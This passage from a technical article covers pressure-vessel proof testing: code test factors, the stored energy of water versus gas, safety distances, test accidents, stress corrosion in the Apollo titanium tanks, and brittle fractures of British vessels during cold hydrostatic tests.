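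Corrosion creates a similar gap. Designers add spare thickness for the metal that will be lost, so the new wall is under less stress in the test. Suppose that a cold vessel needs half an inch of steel and has another eighth of an inch for corrosion. At 1.3 times working pressure, the stress in the new wall is only 1.04 times the stress that the corroded wall will eventually carry at working pressure. The screened crack is then 92 percent of the critical size, and the test guarantees almost nothing about the last years of service. If the buyer and builder agree, UG-99 lets them calculate the test pressure from the full thickness of the new wall, which gives 1.625 times working pressure in this example.

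Every point in the vessel must reach the minimum test pressure. In a tower 100 feet tall, the weight of the water adds about 43 psi at the foot, so a gauge there has to read that much above the minimum. The code sets no upper limit on the test pressure, but the inspector may reject a vessel that the test has visibly distorted.

### Boilers, Division 2 and the European rule

ASME's boiler committee made the same cut in the design factor but kept the test at 1.5 times working pressure. Section I, the boiler code, also forbids a test stress above 90 percent of yield. A boiler stressed to two-thirds of yield at working pressure would reach yield in the test, so its designer has to limit the working stress to 60 percent of yield.

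Division 2 of Section VIII is an alternative set of vessel rules that requires more demanding design work and permits higher stresses. Its hydrostatic factor was 1.25 until 2007, when the committee aligned it with the European Pressure Equipment Directive. The directive requires a test pressure of 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure or 1.25 times the most severe service loading, adjusted for temperature, whichever is greater.

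The European factor of 1.43 conflicted with another Division 2 rule, which caps the test stress at 95 percent of yield. A vessel designed to two-thirds of yield reaches 95.3 percent at 1.43 times working pressure, just over the limit. Lower and colleagues report that the committee came to see the higher factor as burdensome for vessels that would never be sold in Europe. In 2019 the committee went back to 1.25, though buyers can still ask for 1.43.

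The table compares the minimum proof factors. The hot vessel has the stress ratio of 1.5 from the reactor example, and the last column assumes the same toughness in the test and in service.

| Rule | Proof factor, cold vessel | Proof factor, hot vessel | Critical / screened crack size, cold vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division 1, 1992 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Division 1, 2021 | 1.3 | 1.95 | 1.69 |
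| Division 2, 2021 | 1.25 | 1.88 | 1.56 |
| European directive; Division 2, 2007 | 1.43 | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Section I boilers, 2021 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

A higher ratio does not by itself make a safer vessel, because the codes also differ in the stress they allow and the inspection they require. (Tests with gas have lower factors still.)

### What the code test is for

None of these committees derived its factor from a crack size. Lower and colleagues say the test is meant to check for leaks and show that the builder has made the vessel properly, with a good margin above its working pressure. They say it is not meant to verify the vessel's burst pressure, and note in support that the required test pressure differs between codes and even between editions. The test is also not meant to blunt the tips of cracks. The code uses the term "proof test" for a different procedure, in which a builder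 loads a sample part to find the working pressure of a shape that the design formulas do not cover.

The details of UG-99 are consistent with a test meant to find leaks. After applying the full test pressure, the builder lowers the pressure to the test pressure divided by 1.3, and someone examines every joint. UG-99 sets no minimum time at full pressure. Paint can seal a small leak, so the 2021 edition forbids painting the welds before the test unless the buyer allows it. The edition forbids it altogether for vessels that will hold lethal substances.

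The code test is in any case poor at finding cracks that have not yet gone through the wall. The handbook's vessel reached 159 ksi in its test, about seven times the 22.4 ksi that the code test produces in the 60 ksi steel. At 22.4 ksi, and with the handbook's toughness of 90 ksi√in, a semicircular surface crack would have to be about 10 inches deep to break the vessel, and most walls are far thinner than that. A crack half an inch deep would break it only if the toughness were about 20 ksi√in or less, which is very low even for cold, brittle steel. Stresses left by welding, or concentrated around a nozzle, add to the stress from pressure and can make a smaller crack run. Without them, the test is more likely to reveal a crack by a leak than by a fracture.

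## Testing with water or with gas, and the danger of the test itself

If a vessel leaks in a water test, the builder repairs the weld and tests the vessel again. If it breaks instead, the harm depends mostly on the energy stored in it. Compressed gas can store hundreds of times as much energy as water at the same pressure, so the ASME code makes water the normal test fluid and allows gas only in particular cases.

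### The energy in water and in gas

A pressure p shrinks water by the fraction p/B, where B is the bulk modulus, about 2,200 MPa. As the pump forces more water in, the pressure rises steadily from zero to p and averages p/2, so a volume V stores

E = p²V/2B

In a vessel of one cubic metre at 10 MPa (1,450 psi), the water shrinks by about 4.5 litres and stores about 23 kJ.

Gas has much further to expand when the vessel opens, and it pushes on its surroundings all the way. The expansion is too quick for much heat to flow in, so the usual calculation, which NIST, the US measurement institute, also uses, assumes none. ASME's *Stored Energy Calculations for Pneumatic Pressure Test* (2008), part of its PCC-2 standard on repairing pressure equipment, gives the result for air or nitrogen:

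E = 2.5pV[1 − (p_a/p)^0.286]

Here p_a is atmospheric pressure, and p is the test pressure measured from a vacuum. At 10 MPa the bracketed term is 0.73, and the cubic metre of air stores about 18 MJ, roughly 800 times as much as the water. ASME counts 4.27 MJ as a kilogram of TNT, so the air is equivalent to 4.3 kg and the water to 5 grams. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives a ratio of only about 200 at similar pressures, but the same precautions would be needed.

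The steel stores energy too. At a hoop stress of 150 MPa, close to the ASME test stress for the 60 ksi steel, the volume of a closed steel cylinder of this size grows by about 1.4 litres. The energy stored in the steel is half the pressure times that increase, or 7 kJ, which brings the total for the water test to about 30 kJ.

Air trapped during filling adds to the stored energy, and it matters most at low pressure. If the crew leaves ten litres of air in the vessel, 1 percent of its volume, the air shrinks to a tenth of a litre at 10 MPa and holds about 2 kJ, which is small compared with the energy in the water. In a test at 1 MPa, the air holds about 1.2 kJ, five times as much as the water.

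Filling a vessel with water and then raising the pressure with an air compressor is far worse. The air pocket no longer shrinks as the pressure rises, and ten litres of air at 10 MPa store about 180 kJ. California FACE's *A Welder Dies When He Is Struck by a Projectile*, a state investigation, describes a welder who tested a truck's hydraulic tank this way, with no regulator or gauge on the air line. The tank burst, and a piece of it hit him in the head.

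### What breaks away

Saville, Skillerne de Bristowe and Richardson, in *Safety in Pressure Testing*, give a way to estimate the speed of fragments from a shattered vessel. They cite experiments in which compressed liquid produced a loud bang but no shock wave, whereas gas normally produces one. When a gas-filled vessel shatters, they estimate that about 40 percent of the energy goes into the fragments and 60 percent into the blast, but the evidence is limited and comes partly from weapons tests. They had no measurements for water, so they cautiously assumed that all of its energy goes into the fragments.

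The steel shell of the one-cubic-metre vessel would weigh about a tonne. Their method gives these results:

| | Water at 10 MPa | Air at 10 MPa |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the fluid | 23 kJ | 18,000 kJ |
| Energy in the stretched steel | 7 kJ | 7 kJ |
| Speed of fragments if the shell shatters | 8 m/s | 120 m/s |
| Speed of a 1 kg plug, 50 mm across, that blows out | 63 m/s | 63 m/s |

A heavy piece of steel can kill at 8 m/s, and a thick-walled vessel that broke in a water test in 1965 threw large fragments. But the more common danger of a water test, shown in the bottom row, is a plug being blown out. Saville and colleagues assume that full pressure pushes the plug until it is two diameters clear of its hole. They apply this assumption to water only because nobody had shown it to be wrong, but it seems reasonable here. The plug sweeps out just a fifth of a litre, while the water and steel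 together can expand by about six litres, so the pressure behind the plug drops very little.

In 1990 a stopper plug blew out of a vessel during a hydrostatic test at Taylor Wharton Cryogenics. OSHA's *Employee struck and killed by projectile* records that it went through a worker's hard hat and killed him. NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, investigated another hydrostatic test in which a gasket failed beside a man on a stepladder. The jet of water knocked him about 20 feet, off a loading dock and onto concrete, and he died of his injuries. Both tests used water, and both workers were close to a fitting under pressure.

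### When builders use gas anyway

Paragraph UG-100 of the ASME code, which Lower and colleagues reprint, allows a gas test for two kinds of vessel. The first is a vessel whose design or supports make it unsafe to fill with water, which weighs a tonne per cubic metre. The second is a vessel that is hard to dry and will be used where traces of the test liquid would be unacceptable. Plants for liquefied natural gas (LNG) often test with gas for this second reason, since their pipes operate far below the freezing point of water. Before the gas test, builders should test the parts of either kind of vessel with water where they can.

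The minimum gas test pressure is 1.1 times working pressure, compared with 1.3 for water, with the same correction for hot vessels. Unlike the water test, the gas test also has a maximum pressure, which UG-100 sets at 1.1 times the highest pressure that the design formulas allow for the new wall at the test temperature. The metal must be at least 17°C warmer than the lowest temperature the vessel is designed for, to reduce the risk of brittle fracture.

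The builder raises the pressure in steps, so a leak may appear before the pressure reaches its peak. For example, a cold vessel with a working pressure of 200 psi has a test pressure of 220 psi. The builder raises the pressure gradually to no more than 110 psi, then in steps of about 22 psi to 220, and then lowers it to 200 for long enough to examine the vessel.

The lower factor makes the test safer but less informative. For the handbook's steel vessel, a gas test at the code minimum would be useless for screening cracks, since even a factor of 1.125 guarantees nothing. The minimum is also below the 1.21 times working pressure that the code allows in a fire, so a vessel tested only with gas could be exposed to a higher pressure in service than it was in the test.

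Chemical Engineering argues that gas tests are justifiable only when careful fabrication and nondestructive inspection have made a failure very unlikely. ASME's standard gives the example of a new stainless steel piping system with four untested welds and too much volume to test in the usual way. If ultrasound or X-rays show that the welds are sound, the owner may decide that the risk of a gas test is acceptable, although the inspection has by then revealed most of what a test could about those welds.

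### How far away to stand

PCC-2 converts the stored energy to kilograms of TNT and calculates a distance in metres:

R = 20 × (kg of TNT)^(1/3)

The formula uses a cube root because a blast spreads through a volume of air, so eight times the energy carries the same effects only twice as far. For the cubic metre of air at 10 MPa, R is about 32 metres. The standard also sets minimum distances of 30 metres for energies up to 135.5 MJ and 60 metres for energies above that, up to 271 MJ. People must stay at least as far away as the greater of R and the minimum. Above 271 MJ, only the formula applies.

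If a site is too small, the engineer may replace the 20 with a lower number from a table of blast effects. The table gives 20 for broken windows (about 32 metres for the same vessel), 12 for ruptured eardrums (about 19 metres), 6 for lung damage (about 10 metres) and 2 for death (about 3 metres).

Those figures are for blast, and flying metal can travel much further. Michigan State University investigated the death of a man who was filling a storage tank with compressed air when the tank tore away from its base. It flew about 500 feet (150 metres), over the plant fence and a bank's parking lot. The blast formula requires a distance that great only when the stored energy is equivalent to at least about 440 kg of TNT.

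After PCC-2 was published, *New Criteria for Safety Distances during Pneumatic Pressure Testing* (2018), a conference paper from the industrial gas and LNG industries, stated that there was still no commonly recognised guidance on safe distances.

### An air test in Kidderminster

On 8 December 2011, Filtration Service Engineering, a firm in Kidderminster, England, tested a 335-litre vessel because it doubted the welding. SHP reported the finding of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, that the firm used compressed air "instead of simply filling it with water". Manufacturing Management's *Engineering company fined after worker loses legs in explosion* reports that the factory's air supply was connected directly to an opening in the vessel, with a hand valve and a pressure gauge. The pressure rose until the vessel exploded.

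The vessel tore into two parts. One part hit a 51-year-old worker and drove him into a cabinet against a wall, and the blast threw a fire extinguisher through a wooden staircase. The man spent months in hospital and lost both legs. The firm pleaded guilty to a safety offence and had to pay a £30,000 fine and £15,325 in costs, as Occupational Health & Safety's *UK Engineering Firm Fined After Pressure Testing Explosion* (2014) reports.

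At about 7 bar (0.7 MPa), a common pressure for factory air lines, the air in the vessel would have held about 300 kJ of energy. The same volume of water would have held about 40 joules, roughly the energy of a brick dropped from chest height, and the stretched steel would have added a few hundred joules at most. If the welds had failed in a water test, the damage would probably have been limited to a wet floor and a scrapped vessel.

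Saville and colleagues treat the hazard of a test as a combination of the stored energy and the uncertainty about whether the equipment can hold it. The Kidderminster firm had good reason to test the vessel, but its doubts about the welds were also a strong reason not to use air.

### Other accidents with gas

A larger accident happened in 2009 at an LNG terminal under construction in Shanghai, when about 500 metres of piping burst into fragments as workers pumped air into it. Shanghai Daily's *Probe continues into death blast* quotes the head of the city's work safety administration as saying that the pipes burst at 12.3 MPa, below their design pressure of 15.6 MPa. A flying steel rod killed a worker in his bed, and fragments injured 15 others. Investigators had not found the cause when the article was published. The pipes failed at 79 percent of their design pressure, so a crew cannot assume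 that the danger begins only above that pressure.

Air also contains oxygen, which can make a test dangerous even if the vessel holds. Health and Safety Matters' *Sheffield company fined £700,000 after worker killed* (2020) reports that in Sheffield in 2015, a worker at Chesterfield Special Cylinders was leak testing eight 1,500-litre cylinders with compressed air. Each cylinder contained 1.5 litres of an oil-based corrosion inhibitor. The regulator found that the inhibitor got into the test manifold while the worker was venting the air and ignited under pressure, according to IMCA's safety notice *UK HSE*. The manifold broke apart and the shrapnel killed him.

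Nitrogen would have removed the oxygen but not the stored energy. IMechE, Britain's institution of mechanical engineers, describes a nitrogen test on an offshore drilling rig in 2009 in which a relief valve opened. The thrust of the escaping gas swung the assembly through 90 degrees, and it struck and killed a crew member.

### The price of a higher test pressure

A test can also be expensive when nobody is hurt. On 21 November 2025, SpaceX lost Booster 18, the first of a new version of its Starship rocket's lower stage, during what the company called gas system pressure testing. NASASpaceflight (2025) reported that the liquid oxygen tank had ruptured, and suspected from photographs that a composite gas bottle had failed. Bloomberg's *SpaceX's New Starship Booster Bursts Apart in Ground Test* (2025) reports that SpaceX gave no cause and said its teams needed time to investigate. The company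 also said that the booster had no propellant or engines on board and that staff were at a safe distance, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX issues statement on Starship V3 Booster 18 anomaly*.

Ars Technica's *SpaceX's next-gen Super Heavy booster aces four days of "cryoproof" testing* (2026) reports that the replacement booster passed its proof tests the following February. It flew on 22 May 2026, six months after the rupture. SpaceX lost a booster in the test, but a similar rupture with a full load of propellant would probably have done much more damage.

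A higher test pressure also breaks vessels that would have served safely, as Chell and colleagues warn. Suppose the owner of the handbook's steel vessel needs only one year of service. A crack 0.25 inches deep would take about a year to break the vessel, and a test at a proof factor of 1.42 would break any vessel with a deeper crack. A test at 1.59 would also break vessels with cracks between 0.20 and 0.25 inches deep, even though those vessels would have lasted the year.

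The harsher test gives some protection if the steel is tougher than assumed. If its toughness were 100 ksi√in instead of 90, the test at 1.42 could miss a crack 0.31 inches deep, which would break the vessel after about five months. The test at 1.59 would still guarantee that the vessel lasts the year.

Suppose the harsher test breaks ten extra vessels in every batch of 1,000, and a failure in service costs 100 times as much as a vessel broken on the test stand. The harsher test then saves the owner money if it prevents more than one service failure in every ten batches.

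Chell and colleagues expect the best test pressure to rise as tests and test failures become cheaper. Testing with gas favors a lower pressure, because a vessel that bursts under gas can destroy the test stand and kill people nearby. They also see little point in running this risk to remove cracks smaller than those an inspector could readily find by other means. But where no reliable inspection exists, they do not consider the cost of a proof test, or the damage it might do, enough reason to skip it.

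## Apollo's titanium tanks and the fluids that cracked them

The choice of fluid also matters because stress corrosion can make a crack grow under steady pressure. NASA had two such cases in the Apollo spacecraft's propellant tanks. The first, in 1965, involved an oxidiser with which the tanks had already passed a month-long test. The second, in 1966, involved a liquid that engineers had chosen for safety.

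Apollo's main engine burned Aerozine 50, a hydrazine fuel, with nitrogen tetroxide as the oxidiser. Both are toxic, and they ignite on contact. The main tanks were about 51 inches in diameter and 14 feet long, with walls about 0.055 inches thick. They were made of Ti-6Al-4V, a titanium alloy with 6 percent aluminium and 4 percent vanadium. According to Williamson's *Stress Corrosion Cracking of Ti-6Al-4V Titanium Alloy in Various Fluids* (1969), textbooks had called titanium immune to stress corrosion until a few years earlier.

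### An oxidiser that became too pure

In early 1964, two main tanks held nitrogen tetroxide for 30 days at their maximum operating stress, about 100 ksi, without failing. In January 1965, a smaller tank, for the thrusters that turn the spacecraft, failed a similar test at about the same stress. *A Case History of Titanium Stress Corrosion in Nitrogen Tetroxide* (Johnson, Kappelt and Korb, 1966) describes the search for the cause. The investigators suspected that chlorides had contaminated that one tank during manufacture, so the subcontractor, Bell Aerosystems, tested ten more. The first burst 34 hours after reaching the test temperature of 41°C and the test pressure. Three others burst in the next nine hours, and each failed tank had thousands of cracks.

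North American Aviation, the prime contractor, could not reproduce the failures. More than 300 of its titanium samples survived in oxidiser bought to the same military specification. The company suspected that something in its oxidiser was protecting the metal, so it purified some as thoroughly as it could, and samples in the purified oxidiser failed. When Bell chilled oxidiser from several sources, North American's was green because it contained dissolved nitric oxide, while the rest was yellow.

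In June 1964, an extra purification step began removing the traces of nitric oxide that manufacture had left in nitrogen tetroxide. The specification did not require measuring nitric oxide, so the purified oxidiser still met the specification. When the investigators retested a main tank in oxidiser without nitric oxide, it failed in 51 hours. The 1964 tests were good evidence about the oxidiser in those two tanks, but not about what suppliers later delivered under the same name.

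A proof test could not have prevented these failures, because it can only screen out cracks that exist when the tank is tested. A single tank had thousands of cracks, so most of them must have started while the titanium was exposed to the oxidiser.

### Methanol as a safe substitute

In October 1966, a main propellant tank ruptured inside an Apollo service module, the part of the spacecraft that carried the main engine. Johnson (1973), in *Apollo Experience Report*, calls it the most damaging pressure vessel failure of the programme. The tank was pressurised and full of methanol, which engineers were using instead of the toxic fuel to check the propulsion system. Methanol has a similar density and viscosity to the fuel and leaves no residue. Engineers had approved methanol after a literature search found no sign of a problem, but they had not tested it on the tank's titanium alloy. Another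 fuel tank had already leaked during a methanol test that year.

Johnston, Johnson and colleagues cut specimens from the remains of both tanks and held them under constant load in various fluids (*Stress-Corrosion Cracking of Ti-6Al-4V Alloy in Methanol*, 1967). Only the specimens in methanol failed, and the others lasted at least a hundred times as long without breaking.

Several spacecraft systems had passed the same methanol test before these failures, possibly because the methanol was damp. Methanol absorbs water from the air, and Johnston and colleagues found that as little as 1 percent of water greatly slowed the attack. Purer methanol was therefore more dangerous, as purer oxidiser had been. Adding water would not have reliably prevented cracking. In Williamson's tests, a quarter of a percent of water protected smooth specimens for six months, but ten parts per million of chloride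 cracked specimens within two days even when the methanol contained 1 percent of water.

### What the proof test had guaranteed

The proof test for the main fuel tanks stressed the cylinder wall to about 140 ksi, compared with 105 ksi at maximum operating pressure, which gave a proof factor of 1.33. NASA asked Boeing to work out what that test guaranteed in each of the fluids the tanks might hold. *The Flaw Growth Characteristics of 6Al-4V Titanium* (Tiffany and Masters, 1967) reports the results.

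Their rule starts from a limit that Boeing had already used for fatigue. If the toughness does not change, a crack that survives a test at α times the service stress returns to service with

K < KIc/α

This limit also holds in thin walls, where the square law fails. For these tanks, the screened crack size was 0.023 inches, or 72 percent of the critical crack size of 0.032 inches. The square law predicts 56 percent.

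If the fluid's threshold is more than 1/α of the fracture toughness, no crack that survived the test can grow under steady pressure. With a proof factor α of 1.33, the threshold has to be at least 75 percent of the toughness. Viking's engineers later relied on the same rule.

### Thresholds in seven fluids

To measure the thresholds, the Boeing team used specimens from titanium forgings and from the welds of Apollo tanks. They cut a small notch in each specimen and grew it into a sharp crack with light, repeated loading. They then held the specimen under a steady load with the fluid against the crack, usually for one or two days. If the specimen did not break, they marked the crack front with a few more load cycles, pulled the specimen apart and looked for crack growth. They repeated this at lower loads until a specimen neither broke nor showed growth.

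The table gives the lower of the values for forged metal and weld, and the proof factor that each listed value would require. Monomethylhydrazine is another fuel, and Freon MF is a solvent used in place of the oxidiser in system checks.

| Fluid | Temperature (°C) | Threshold as a fraction of toughness | Proof factor required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled water | 18 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Water with sodium chromate, a corrosion inhibitor | 22 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
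| Nitrogen tetroxide with nitric oxide | 21 | 0.81 | 1.23 |
| Nitrogen tetroxide with nitric oxide | 41 | 0.69 | 1.45 |
| Aerozine 50 | 43 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Monomethylhydrazine | 41 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Freon MF | 18–29 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Methanol | 22 | 0.24 | 4.2 |

The tanks' proof factor of 1.33 was enough for water and cool oxidiser, and only just enough for the warm fuels. It was too low for oxidiser at 41°C, and far too low for Freon MF and methanol.

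The rule does not cover fatigue. Tiffany and Masters estimated that about 170 full cycles would deepen a crack from 0.023 to 0.026 inches, enough for it to start growing steadily in Aerozine 50 at room temperature.

### Why no proof test could have cleared methanol

The forged metal in the tank wall had a toughness of 45.8 ksi√in, so its threshold in methanol was about 11 ksi√in. For a long, shallow crack 0.003 inches deep, at the maximum operating stress,

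K = 1.1 × 105 × √(π × 0.003) ≈ 11 ksi√in

A crack less than a tenth of a millimetre deep could therefore grow until it broke the tank, and the proof test could miss one nearly eight times as deep. Cracks also grew fast in methanol. One specimen loaded to 63 percent of its toughness broke in 2.2 hours.

A proof test that guaranteed safety in methanol would need a factor of 1/0.24, or about 4.2. The test stress would then be about 440 ksi, but the forgings that Boeing tested broke at between 166 and 178 ksi, so a sound tank would burst at about 1.6 or 1.7 times its operating pressure, long before the test could screen out the dangerous cracks. Keeping the test at 140 ksi and cutting the operating stress to about 34 ksi would have required a wall three times as thick. Even a test at 4.2 times the operating pressure would only have dealt with cracks already in the metal, but Williamson's smooth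 specimens, bent to a very high stress, cracked in methanol within three to five days.

Before a methanol test, the owner knew that no crack in the tank was deeper than 0.023 inches. In a tank that survived the test, a crack might have grown to just under 0.032 inches, the critical size at 105 ksi, so Tiffany and Masters could not guarantee any further life at that stress in any liquid. They suggested either repeating the proof test or limiting the stress to about 85 ksi in Aerozine 50 at 21°C. At 85 ksi, a 0.032-inch crack has a stress intensity of 81 percent of the toughness, just below the fluid's threshold of 82 percent.

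### Steel that cracked in its own water test

Of the seven fluids tested with titanium, distilled water had the highest threshold, but it can be a bad test fluid for very strong steel. Johnson describes two solid-fuel rocket motor cases, made of steel with a tensile strength of at least 210 ksi, that ruptured during their hydrostatic acceptance tests. Welding had left tight cracks that inspectors missed, and the test water caused stress corrosion at those cracks. The makers switched to hydraulic fluid and tightened their welding and inspection procedures.

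The water test revealed real cracks, but it may have broken motor cases that would have worked. A motor case carries its full pressure once, for a short time, and Tiffany and Masters suggested that such cases might not need to stay below the threshold. A crack too small to break the case during firing could still grow to failure while the case was held full of pressurized water.

A steel oxygen vessel failed because testers had immersed it in water during its hydrostatic test, and the water attacked a small defect on its outer surface. Investigators found nickel plating inside the defect, so the defect must have existed before the vessel was plated. After the failure, testers used oil and stopped immersing the vessels.

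A water test can also damage titanium, because a crack can grow even in distilled water when its stress intensity is above 86 percent of the toughness. Tiffany and Masters therefore recommended keeping the time at proof pressure short.

### New rules for propellants and test fluids

NASA considered two ways to save about $45 million worth of titanium tanks it had already bought. The first was to blast the inner surface with glass beads, which leaves it in compression. A small tank treated this way survived 30 days at 90 ksi, but a treated main tank failed where its wall was dented, because bending there added to the hoop stress. The second was to put nitric oxide back into the oxidiser, and NASA wrote a new specification that required it.

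The specification required at least 0.40 percent nitric oxide. Masters (1968), in *Cyclic & Sustained Load Flaw Growth Characteristics of 6Al-4V Titanium*, found that the threshold rose steadily as nitric oxide increased from about 0.30 to 0.65 percent, and advised raising the minimum. The more serious danger was an abrupt drop in the threshold below 0.18 percent, which Bixler (1972) reported in *Flaw Growth of 6Al-4V STA Titanium in Nitrogen Tetroxide*.

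NASA also stopped relying on the specification alone. Before loading a spacecraft, it tested samples from the flight supply on stressed, precracked pieces of the tank alloy, according to Johnson. After the methanol failure, the Manned Spacecraft Center required compatibility tests for every new pressure vessel material and every new test fluid.

Freon MF shows why the test pieces need cracks. Williamson kept smooth, highly stressed specimens in it for two years and none failed, so he listed it among the fluids that did not cause stress corrosion. In Boeing's tests, cracked weld specimens failed in Freon MF within hours. Williamson warned against pressurising titanium tanks with any fluid on his list until that fluid had been tested on precracked specimens.

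Engineers still have to measure the threshold for each new propellant. *Fracture Mechanics Testing of Titanium 6Al-4V in LMP-103S Propellant* (Mulkey, McGuinness and Sampson, 2024) reports tests that held cracked specimens of the same alloy in a newer propellant for 1,000 hours at 50°C. The forged metal had a threshold of at least 22.5 ksi√in and a toughness of about 45 ksi√in, so the 1/α rule would require a proof factor of up to 2. Their example tank carries a stress of up to 95 ksi, and doubling that to 190 ksi would exceed the metal's tensile strength of 166 ksi. They instead assume the tank has a crack just too small for inspectors to find, and calculate whether it could grow to failure within four times the tank's service life.

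### The Apollo 13 oxygen tank

In April 1970 an oxygen tank failed and crippled Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon. The review board traced the failure to a fire in the wiring inside the tank, but its design panel also considered whether a crack could have caused it. In *Report of Design Panel*, Himmel and colleagues (1970) call the proof test "the last, and should be the best, flaw detection procedure" for a pressure vessel. They write that the test should ideally break any vessel with a flaw that could grow to critical size in later use.

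They could not calculate a screened crack size from KIc. The tank was made of Inconel 718, a nickel alloy so tough, in a wall so thin, that it would tear rather than shatter. They therefore imagined a long gap in the weld around the tank's equator, where the metal had failed to fuse, and assumed that the remaining metal would give way when its stress reached the weld's tensile strength. If the gap takes up a fraction A/B of the wall thickness, the largest that can survive the test is

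A/B = 1 − (wall stress / tensile strength) = 1 − 71/158 = 0.55

A tank with a gap more than halfway through the weld could therefore have passed the proof test. But the panel thought such a gap was very unlikely to grow during the mission. The tank ran below its proof pressure and the weld was stronger in the cold, so the metal beside the gap would carry about 63 percent of the stress needed to break it. The heaters caused small pressure cycles about twice an hour, and the panel expected fatigue to become a concern only after hundreds of cycles.

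The panel used much the same reasoning as Tiffany and Masters for crack growth under steady load. It took the threshold for growth without an aggressive fluid to be about 90 percent of the breaking load. No later pressure had exceeded 85 percent of the last proof pressure. The panel called its model "rather crude" and planned to check it on specimens with large, deep cracks.

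## Vessels that broke in cold tests, and tests too warm to vouch for service

The weld in Apollo 13's oxygen tank was stronger in the cold. Ordinary vessel steel also gains some strength as it cools, but it is brittle below its transition temperature. The water in an unheated British workshop can be cold enough to make it brittle. Two very large vessels broke while being tested with such water, within about five months of each other, though both were meant to run hot. A vessel that passes in warm water and later runs cold is more dangerous, because the test does not show whether the steel is brittle at its service temperature.

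### The ammonia converter at Wolverhampton

In December 1965 the boilermaker John Thompson was testing an ammonia converter for the chemical company ICI's plant at Immingham. *John Thompson pressure vessel*, from the British welding institute TWI, describes a cylinder 18.2 metres long with an inside diameter of 1.7 metres. Its 150 mm thick wall was made of steel alloyed with manganese, chromium, molybdenum and vanadium, and the vessel weighed 167 tonnes. The working pressure was 35 MPa at 120°C. The test required 48 MPa, a proof factor of 1.37, at a temperature of at least 7°C.

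The bolted joint at the flange kept leaking, so the crew had to pressurise the vessel several times. When the pressure first reached 34 MPa, slightly below the working pressure, the vessel broke with "a kind of dull thud". The air and water were colder than 10°C. Four large pieces flew off, and one of about two tonnes went through the workshop wall and landed 46 metres away. One person had a minor injury. The vessel held about 40 cubic metres of water, so although water stores little energy per litre, the total at that pressure was roughly 10 MJ.

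The fracture had started at two small cracks in the forged flange, beside the weld that joined it to the shell. The cracks lay about 15 mm below the outer surface, in patches with too much carbon and alloying metal. Hydrogen probably caused them. The steel in those patches was more prone to hydrogen cracking, and the welders had stopped heating the joint as soon as they finished it, so hydrogen near the surface had little time to escape.

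From there the cracks ran into the weld metal. The makers had heated the flange and the first ring of the shell in a furnace. Six hours at 620 to 660°C should have toughened the weld and relieved its residual stress, but investigators later estimated that the weld had reached only 520 to 610°C. They measured its toughness with the Charpy test, which records the energy a small notched bar absorbs when a pendulum breaks it. The weld metal absorbed between 12 and 25 joules at 7°C, while the specification required 38 joules at 20°C.

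Residual stress helps to explain how small cracks could break such a thick wall below its working pressure. At a pressure of 34 MPa, the hoop stress was about 193 MPa. If the weld metal had a toughness of 40 MPa√m, a plausible value for steel this brittle, a round crack buried in the wall would have to be about 67 mm across to start a fracture under the hoop stress alone. With another 300 MPa of residual stress from welding, a 10 mm crack would be enough.

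Another brittle fracture also suggests that heat treatment after welding helps. TWI's *Robert Jenkins pressure vessel* describes a vessel made of two sections bolted together. Only the larger section had been heat treated after welding, and a fracture 4.3 metres long ran through the smaller one. The larger section survived despite its thicker wall and, if both sections held the same pressure, its higher hoop stress. However, the fracture began at the weld of a manhole plate, so heat treatment may not be the whole explanation.

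Proper heat treatment might not have kept the Wolverhampton vessel from breaking in such cold water. When investigators reheated pieces of it at 650°C for six hours, the weld metal became much tougher, but only at 20°C and above. The specification required toughness tests at 20°C but allowed the pressure test at 7°C. The British Welding Research Association recommended pressure-testing vessels above their transition temperature and using fracture mechanics to set the limits for thick, strong steels.

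TWI's *Fawley crude oil storage tank* records an earlier failure in Britain, when a steel tank 42 metres across collapsed in February 1952 during a test with water at 4°C. The crew had halted the test once, when a crack 0.6 metres long appeared. TWI attributes the collapse to a small defect at a repair weld that had probably embrittled the surrounding steel.

### The boiler drum at Cockenzie

On 6 May 1966 a boiler drum exploded during a hydrostatic test at Cockenzie power station in Scotland. It was 68 feet long and 5.5 feet in diameter, weighed 164 tons, and was made of Ducol W30, which has the same alloying elements as the steel at Wolverhampton. Theobald (1984), in *Pressure Vessel Failures*, gives its design pressure as 2,775 psi at 390°C. It broke at 3,980 psi, 1.43 times that pressure, on a morning when the temperature was 44°F (7°C). Two lengthwise fractures, each 16 feet long, split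 one end of the drum. Most of the broken plate stayed attached to the connecting pipes.

The inquiry traced the fracture to a crack at the edge of a weld, where a feed-water nozzle met an angle bracket. The crack had probably formed during stress relief, a furnace treatment meant to make welded vessels safer. *Fracture* (Irvine, 1970), a set of lectures by an engineer from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, includes a photograph of the crack's surface, whose blackening is consistent with the crack having been open in the furnace. The inquiry recommended that inspectors examine nozzle welds, preferably with ultrasound, after all heat treatment is complete, because the treatment can cause cracks that an earlier inspection would miss.

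Vessels of the same steel had failed at two other sites, one of them the Sizewell nuclear power station. Engineers later repaired about nineteen nozzle welds in other Ducol W30 drums with the drums in place. Such breaks were rare among British vessels overall. Theobald cites a survey of 12,700 vessels in which ten had failed before entering service, three catastrophically.

### Why a vessel can survive several tests and break in the next

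Irvine counts five pressure cycles for the Cockenzie drum and four for the Wolverhampton vessel. Even if those counts include the cycle in which each vessel broke, both had already held pressure at least three times.

The cracks may have grown a little in each cycle, but Irvine leaves this open. Ordinary fatigue is too slow to have extended them much. At the fastest rate in the Air Force handbook's growth table, adjusted for a vessel that loses all its pressure between cycles, five cycles would deepen a crack by less than a thousandth of an inch. That could break the vessel only if the crack was already about to run. Cracks can grow much faster when K is close to the toughness and the metal at the tip begins to tear, and hydrogen can extend a crack under steady pressure.

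A vessel can break in its next test even if the crack has not grown. If K reached 90 percent of the toughness in the last test, the crack will run when the pressure is 11 percent higher, or when colder water makes the steel 10 percent less tough. At the same pressure and toughness, the crack would have to be 23 percent deeper to run. At Wolverhampton the pressure had never reached 34 MPa before, which is enough to explain the failure. A crack tip can also move into less tough metal, as happened there when the cracks passed from the forging into the weld.

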